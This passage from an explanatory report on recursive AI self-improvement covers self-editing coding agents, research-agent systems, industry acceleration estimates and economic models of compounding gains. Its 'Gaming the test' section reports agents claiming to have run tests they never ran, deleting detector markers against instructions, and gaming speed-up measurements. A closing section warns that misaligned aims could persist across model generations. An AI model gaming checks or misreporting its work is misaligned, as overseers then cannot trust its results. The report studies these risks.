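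The run in which the first agent made every modification is the most relevant to recursion. It improved early and then levelled off, so the full system's last ten points or so seem to come from agents that had become better at modifying agents. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% when the first agent made every modification, which also supports this explanation. But self-modification without an archive achieved almost nothing, so the search method mattered at least as much as the agents' improvement at modifying agents.

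The compared runs also had the same number of rounds but different costs. The full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. The better agents were more expensive to run, and an agent that makes several attempts at each task will tend to score higher for that reason alone. Chance is less of a concern, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

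The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot had used OpenAI's o3-mini. With either of two Claude models, it scored little more than a point higher than the first agent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a similar system without the same open-ended archive search, reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

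*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a two-agent system from the company Weco. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees only a public score while it works, and the system keeps or discards each rewrite based on a separate score on hidden data.

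Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them beat the best grade so far, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, got 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Picking the highest of a hundred noisy grades favours versions that scored well by chance, so the results on four outside tests are more informative.

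| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, points) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (research code, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent was clearly better than the starting one. Its lead over the production agent is clear on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the lead is about the size of the measurement error or smaller. The WeatherBench 2 result comes from only three runs of one task. The version from step 47 did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, so the second half of the run substantially improved results only on ALE-Bench.

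Some of the gain probably came from shorter prompts. The starting agent, which the team had pared down, put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent used a brief summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the tests and left more of the budget for new attempts. It also divided its effort among five strategies, whereas the starting agent had always refined its best solution.

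AIDE² is recursive in a limited sense. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next, but the production agent, not the improved one, did all the rewriting. The production agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

### Gaming the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes reported passing tests that it had never run. When the prompt contained a very long history, Claude, the model the system used, would write out a command to run tests, followed by their output, without running anything. In one record it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had verified.

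Zhang and colleagues then used the system to look for an agent that didn't invent tool calls. The agent's software added a marker to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the marker also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 with real fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another got the full 2 points after two modifications because it had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector no longer worked.

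This is reward hacking by an agent that could edit the evidence against it. Cheating was less frequent when the researchers hid the detection code, as they had here, but hiding it was not enough because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced. In the main experiments, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements, but the researchers read the changes and found no sign of answers written into the code.

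Cheating became less common in AIDE², although nobody had asked for this. Srikanth and colleagues had each agent speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked how much of the speed-up remained when those programs ran inside a real training job. The starting agent gamed the measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. One accepted change added a reminder that the model would be scored on hidden data, which may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

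The final agent also repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may account for part of the rise in the agent's grade. Because the agent could edit the scoring, it could also have made a less benign change.

### Writing its own training data

Neither system changed the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that lets a model influence its own weights by writing training data. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it. SEAL uses a standard procedure to train a separate copy of the model on each set, then tests each copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. SEAL rewards the set that helps most and trains the model to write more statements like those.

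The table shows how well the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered the questions after training on different material, either for one passage at a time or for 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
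| Passage and its own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL made the model better at writing its own training material, by about seven points for single passages and three for the larger batch. This is closer to recursion than a higher test score would be, because the model uses that skill to update itself.

The method also worked on simple visual puzzles, where a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to vary the examples and how fast to learn from them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 20% of attempts before SEAL training and 72.5% after. But the test used only eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, and human-designed settings solved all eight.

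SEAL needed only two rounds to overtake GPT-4.1's material, and later rounds added little. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Each set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the procedure had to train and test a model every time, whereas checking a mathematics answer is almost instant. Someone also had to supply questions and answers for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view, which would remove that need but bring back the problem of a model marking its own work.

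### Editing only text

Editing instructions and memory takes less compute than retraining, and people can read the changes. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that edits only its instructions, its memory and its "skills", which are written procedures that the model loads when it needs them. The same model does the tasks and revises the text, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher.

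The test used 9,288 files from an invented law firm. A typical question asks for the firm's most recent signed merger agreement that bars the seller from looking for other buyers. A larger model grades each answer, which passes only if it meets every item on a marking scheme. Recursa first explores the files and sets itself practice questions. It then works through 150 training tasks with feedback, split among several copies of the model. Each copy diagnoses failures, edits the text and keeps the edits that fix errors without causing new ones. A parent copy merges the results and records which ways of dividing the tasks and editing the text worked, so the system can adjust how it learns.

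On 100 new tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 30% without learning and 55% with it. Qwen3.8-Flash went from 35% to 46%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training tasks, while exploring the files mainly saved time. In one case, the model looked only for clauses headed "No-Shop" before learning. Afterward, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it prohibited, and found a later agreement.

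These gains came quickly and may be somewhat inflated. The system ran for five rounds, but the headline results come from the second round for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen. DeepSeek's first round did better than its second on the training tasks (51.3% against 48.7%) but worse on the new ones (48% against 55%), so the 55% may be partly due to the choice of round.

In the longer term, Zhu and colleagues plan to train the model on the accumulated text and let the system improve its scaffold as well, which would combine the self-editing loop with the data flywheel. They describe this extension as "ongoing work", and both the model and the scaffold stayed fixed in the published experiments.

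### Has the improver improved?

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public summary by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind that system, asks whether self-improvement could "catalyze future self-improvement". A rising score isn't enough to show this, because a system that never got better at improving itself could still raise its score. For example, it could go from 20% to 30% in ten rounds and to 40% in the next ten.

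The way to find out is to separate the improver from the system it improves. Let gain(I, S, B) be the increase in score that an improver I achieves when it starts from system S with budget B. If I₀ is the original improver and I₁ the improved one, the improvement is recursive when

gain(I₁, S, B) > gain(I₀, S, B).

Both improvers must start from the same fresh system, because a system that has already been improved has less room for further gains. In the example, the improver from round ten would get the original 20% system and ten rounds to work on it. If it brought that system to 35%, compared with the first improver's 30%, it would have become better at improving. The tasks should also be new, or the improver might succeed by remembering what worked before. Even a clear pass would show only one step of recursion. For the gains to compound, each new improver would have to beat the one before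 it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed modifier is a rough version of this test, but the spending was unequal and the tasks were familiar. The system also chose parents largely by how well they solved programming problems, which doesn't necessarily show how well they can improve agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by judging an agent on the success of all its descendants.

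Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the ideal in *Hyperagents*. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang also led, the procedure for suggesting improvements was fixed. In the new system, the agent can edit that procedure too. The team let the system evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated walking robot. They then froze the evolved procedure and gave it 50 rounds to build an agent for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

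Starting from the same basic agent, the evolved improver had a median gain of 62 percentage points over five runs, while the original improver's median gain was zero. Transferring the agent evolved for the old tasks, without the evolved improver, gave a median gain of 10 points. The evolved improver had added a log of which changes helped and a memory for its conclusions. One conclusion was that a version was accurate but too harsh, and that the next should combine its reasoning with another version's balance. Improvers from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the third task, even after people had adapted that system to the first two.

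This is good evidence that a system can learn a transferable skill of improving agents, but the size of the gap is misleading. The basic agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the 62-point gap comes from learning how to submit an answer. A longer experiment suggests that the evolved improver mostly provided a head start. After 200 rounds of self-modification, the system that began with the evolved agents reached 64% and the one that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance.

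The team also started the evolved improver from a competent grader designed by people, and accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain is a more realistic measure of what the improver can add to a system that already works, but the main results include no matching run with the original improver. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

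Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test", in which the agent from step 47 of the AIDE² run did the rewriting, in competition with the production agent that had created it. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

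Even a tie is somewhat interesting, because the evolved agent descended from a much weaker one and could now do its creator's job about as well. But both improvers were working on the step-47 agent, which had already been through 47 rounds on the same tasks, so there may have been little left for them to improve. A test with a fresh starting agent and new tasks would be more informative but expensive, because every data point requires a complete self-improvement run. Srikanth and colleagues say the extra runs needed for a firm answer would cost too much. Chen and colleagues call rigorous measurement of self-improvement the most neglected part of the field.

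## Whether the gains compound

The argument's fifth premise is that each generation strengthens the next, so the gains compound. Experiments with self-editing agents are too small to show whether this happens at the companies that build the leading models, where compounding would matter most. Those companies have much larger-scale evidence, but it is less controlled and they keep much of it secret.

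Two different loops operate inside these companies. In the data flywheel, a model's selected outputs train its successor. In AI-assisted research, a model helps people build its successor faster by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Public discussion often conflates the two. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, for example, mentions both GPT-5's use of training data from an earlier model and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves algorithms, including ones used to train the models it runs on. The flywheel could stall for lack of checkable problems while AI-assisted research continued to speed up. Nearly all the figures that companies publish concern AI-assisted research.

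### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

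Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let Ȧ be the amount by which A improves per year, and let C be the capabilities of the models. In the baseline version, progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1,

where ε(Ȧ, A) is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and so on.

The elasticity ε(Ȧ, A) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They may give researchers better methods to build on, or they may use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

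Cunningham and colleagues call the product ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, which lets them find better algorithms. Because the two elasticities multiply, the loop is weak if either step is weak.

The threshold is 1 because if A doubles and the yearly improvement also doubles, A keeps growing by the same percentage, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the yearly improvement more than doubles, the percentage rises. Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.3, and the two steps of the core loop have elasticities of 0.6 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If models then became three times as useful for research, the first elasticity would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 and the total would be 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

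The equation dA/dt = A^φ, where φ is the total, shows how much the threshold matters. The table starts from A = 1, and the values of φ and the units of time are illustrative, not estimates.

| Time | φ = 0.6 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 11 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 16 | 148 | Infinite |

Early data can't easily distinguish the three cases, partly because they look similar at first. With φ = 0.6, A still grows elevenfold by time 4, but its growth rate falls by more than 60%. With φ = 1.2, the growth rate reaches five times its initial value by then. The infinite value means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. In practice the elasticities would change long before that, and a period of acceleration could prove temporary.

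### A rough calibration

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues regroup the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into a single number. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third factor about 6.5 in the model's logarithmic units. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.

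A one-point gain in capability must therefore make research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts the product of the three factors at about 0.6. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

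The 9% may well be too high as an average, because the fourfold gain is self-reported, measures the output of staff rather than of research as a whole, and refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the latest points probably added more than the earlier ones, because models have become useful for more kinds of research over time.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list higher estimates. Their formula gives quite different thresholds with these estimates, if everything else is unchanged.

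| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than the formula assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, each unit of research effort achieves less, and the threshold rises.

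In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that matter for the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, especially if broad ones depend on scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first and to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software. Events in 2026 seem to fit this fairly well, since AI solved famous mathematical problems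 but did not get better at judging research proposals.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency almost doubles, but making that process even cheaper would save almost nothing more. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better code can at most double its speed. In both cases, progress would surge and then slow until AI began to help with the remaining parts.

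### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed figures any company has published about its own use of AI. The figures measure AI-assisted research, not the data flywheel.

The figure that has attracted most attention is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies. If researchers spend half their time on coding, and coding and other work combine in the way economists usually assume, then

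productivity gain = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The result hardly changes if code can replace other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. It changes more if the new code is worth less, which could happen because AI may write longer programs to do the same job, and people may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times for each researcher from coding agents, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

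The company as a whole would speed up by less, because research also needs computers. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

A 2.5-fold gain in labour then raises the pace by about 1.7 times. Doubling the pace would require a gain of about 3.5 times.

Staff estimates are higher but less reliable. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more widely and got a median of 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work and 3 times for its speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made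 them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Anthropic also tests its models directly, in one case by having them make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the original program was, so they are weak evidence about full-scale training, but the improvement between models is large. This kind of optimisation might also soon reach a limit.

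Anthropic also tested models' judgement. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's step to the researcher's in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This shows progress between models, but the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

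The most ambitious example is a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a method that works only in the test setting would do little to improve the next Claude.

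### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Unlike the figures on code, the estimate is based on results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included several models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

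In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

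Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

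METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, which would mean that this help alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working independently. The published estimate doesn't separate AI-assisted research from the data flywheel, because better training data and better research methods both raise the final scores.

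Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. AI companies use compute for experiments as well as training. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half once the added compute is counted. However, the extra compute might not have been worth buying without AI's help, so AI's share depends partly on whether the purchase is treated as a separate cause.

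Even if the doubling were certain, it would not show that the gains compound, because a tool that made every researcher twice as fast could double the pace once and have no further effect. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing, so the estimate doesn't test whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

Some signs suggest that the effect is still growing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% condition if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points ahead and the whole gain carried over into research. But METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, and faster work by individual staff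 does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, which changed several times during the assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining research tasks as quickly as it took over the earlier ones, which may have been easier to automate.

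### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, which is closer to a measure of autonomy than of research speed. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam notes that the agents' success rate was only 86% even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He adds that in a chart of Anthropic's research, AI takes part in or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none of them autonomously. These figures are evidence against the idea that AI could soon replace researchers, but weaker evidence against the idea that it could speed up their work, because an agent that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

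Google DeepMind gave the clearest evidence against compounding gains in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

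A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark may reflect a change since October, or it may be compatible with the earlier finding, since AI could contribute a lot to each model without making progress faster than before. An interview is also weaker evidence than an index. The contrast with Anthropic at least shows that having AI write most of the code doesn't guarantee faster progress.

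Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in capabilities more than additional computing power had, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute went into training Claude. If so, algorithmic efficiency has probably grown faster than public estimates suggest, which would lower Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. But "algorithms" here covers everything that makes training more effective. It can include better data, and so perhaps the data flywheel, as well as ideas that people had without AI. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his account partly supports both sides.

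### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but expects friction to keep the gains from compounding. He gives three reasons in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects eight months before METR's assessment.

One reason to doubt that the gains will compound is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together, and Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers earlier excitement about software that designed neural networks automatically, but that software never changed his own job.

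Lambert also expects diminishing returns from using more agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents and perhaps something out of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to suggest similar ideas. People will also continue to decide who gets expensive computing power. The early gains have come from experiments costing less than $1 million a day, and Lambert doubts that companies will give agents working alone billions of dollars' worth of computers.

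Favaro and Clark of Anthropic respond to the first point by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas. They say most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. They also say that acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could concentrate on choosing directions, which is a small share of the work.

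This part of their reply seems too strong. If people have to do 5% of the work themselves and AI does the other 95% s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s).

This is known as Amdahl's law. Speeding up AI's share tenfold makes the whole process 6.9 times faster, speeding it up a hundredfold makes the process 17 times faster, and no speed-up can make it more than 20 times faster. Gains of that size would transform AI research, but they would stop compounding unless AI also took over more of the 5%. Favaro and Clark acknowledge the problem elsewhere in the essay, where they note that human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic.

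METR's findings make Lambert's expectation of roughly linear progress harder to maintain in the short term, at least for tasks with clear answers. They don't refute him, because he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and compared it with the early part of an S-curve, which looks exponential. His case now depends on friction showing up later, as AI takes on the less well-defined parts of research.

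### How much stronger would the loop have to be?

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest a much smaller shortfall, since 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%. In their formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean the 16-point rise in capability had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. That isn't implausible, since it overlaps with the lower part of the range in METR's survey of technical workers and is close to the 1.7 times that Greenblatt's formula gives for Kwa's best guess.

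Naam still expects very rapid progress, including superhuman performance in subjects where machines can generate and check unlimited training data. He doubts this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns to research are diminishing and real research is much messier than the tests. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

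His estimate describes the strength of the loop with 2026's AI and working methods. Each new model may not strengthen the loop by the same amount. If the remaining human tasks limit the speed of research, automating the last of them could have a much larger effect than automating the first.

### The case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in March 2025. They consider AI systems that can do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new models. Such systems could quickly build better ones, which would then do the same. Better software can make AI more capable on existing chips, so this feedback loop doesn't require new ones. That matters because sceptics often object that new chips take years to design and manufacture.

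Whether the gains compound depends on whether AI research speeds up faster than further improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and better software reduces the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which do twice as much research in the same time. The next doubling is harder to find, but it arrives sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much research.

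| Effort needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 |

These numbers are again illustrations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at a ratio of about 1, which corresponds to the middle row, on the border. Their estimate comes from two rough growth rates, so the true value could easily be on either side. The table counts only the number of AI researchers. If better software also makes them more able, acceleration becomes more likely.

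The strongest reason not to read too much into the 9% estimate is that it describes AI that helps people, whose number can't double every time the software improves. With full automation, the labour that limits research would grow along with the software. The loop might therefore look weak for years and then strengthen quickly as AI learned to do the last few tasks that people still did.

But the argument assumes systems that can do everything, and how soon they will exist is one of the main points in dispute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures suggest that AI can't yet complete a whole research project unaided. Forecasts have also been cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple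 by 2029. Those forecasts came before the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

### Computing power for experiments

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and the rest on the final training of its models. How much a fixed supply of compute would slow research depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. The table shows the pace of research when labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed. The middle column uses Greenblatt's formula. The last column uses the same weights but a lower elasticity of substitution (0.5 instead of 1), which makes thinking and experiments harder to substitute for each other.

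| Research labour | Pace, easier to substitute | Pace, harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 2.2 times |

In the middle column, more AI researchers always help, though less than proportionately. In the last column, the pace can never rise by more than 2.2 times, and a runaway loop is impossible without more computers. Past data don't show which column is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. A company could find out by giving its teams random amounts of both, which would be expensive. It could more cheaply ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

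Defenders of the software argument can reply that experiments also get cheaper. An algorithm that halves the cost of training a model halves the cost of many experiments too, so the same computers can run twice as many. Better researchers might also choose more informative experiments, or learn more from small ones. This works only if results from small models hold for large ones, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that many past improvements made a much bigger difference to large models than to small ones. In an extreme version,

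C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. There may be a less discouraging explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so their researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale. With fixed computing power, they might have found different ones.

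Cunningham and colleagues describe a further feedback loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for the computing power and data to improve them further. This is already happening, although investors still provide much of the money. Kwa estimates that tripling compute each year would alone raise the effective input to research by a factor of about 1.6 a year. But this loop is slower because it needs chip factories, power stations and buildings, and local opposition has already led to the cancellation of some American data centres.

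The time each round takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example where each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, the sixth would take less than three months. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, the doublings could not keep speeding up in this way. Each round could still bring a larger gain than the one before, so progress could be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

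## What successive models inherit, and who can see it

A loop in which models help to train their successors could be dangerous even if it never speeds up. Its checks measure whether an answer is right, not what the model is trying to achieve, and a model with bad aims may solve mathematics problems just as well as one with good aims. If one generation's aims influence the next's, a flaw could persist or grow for many generations while test scores keep rising. This could be catastrophic if people gradually handed over AI research, and then much else, to models whose aims they had misjudged, and a faster loop would leave them less time to notice the mistake.

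### Traits that spread with success

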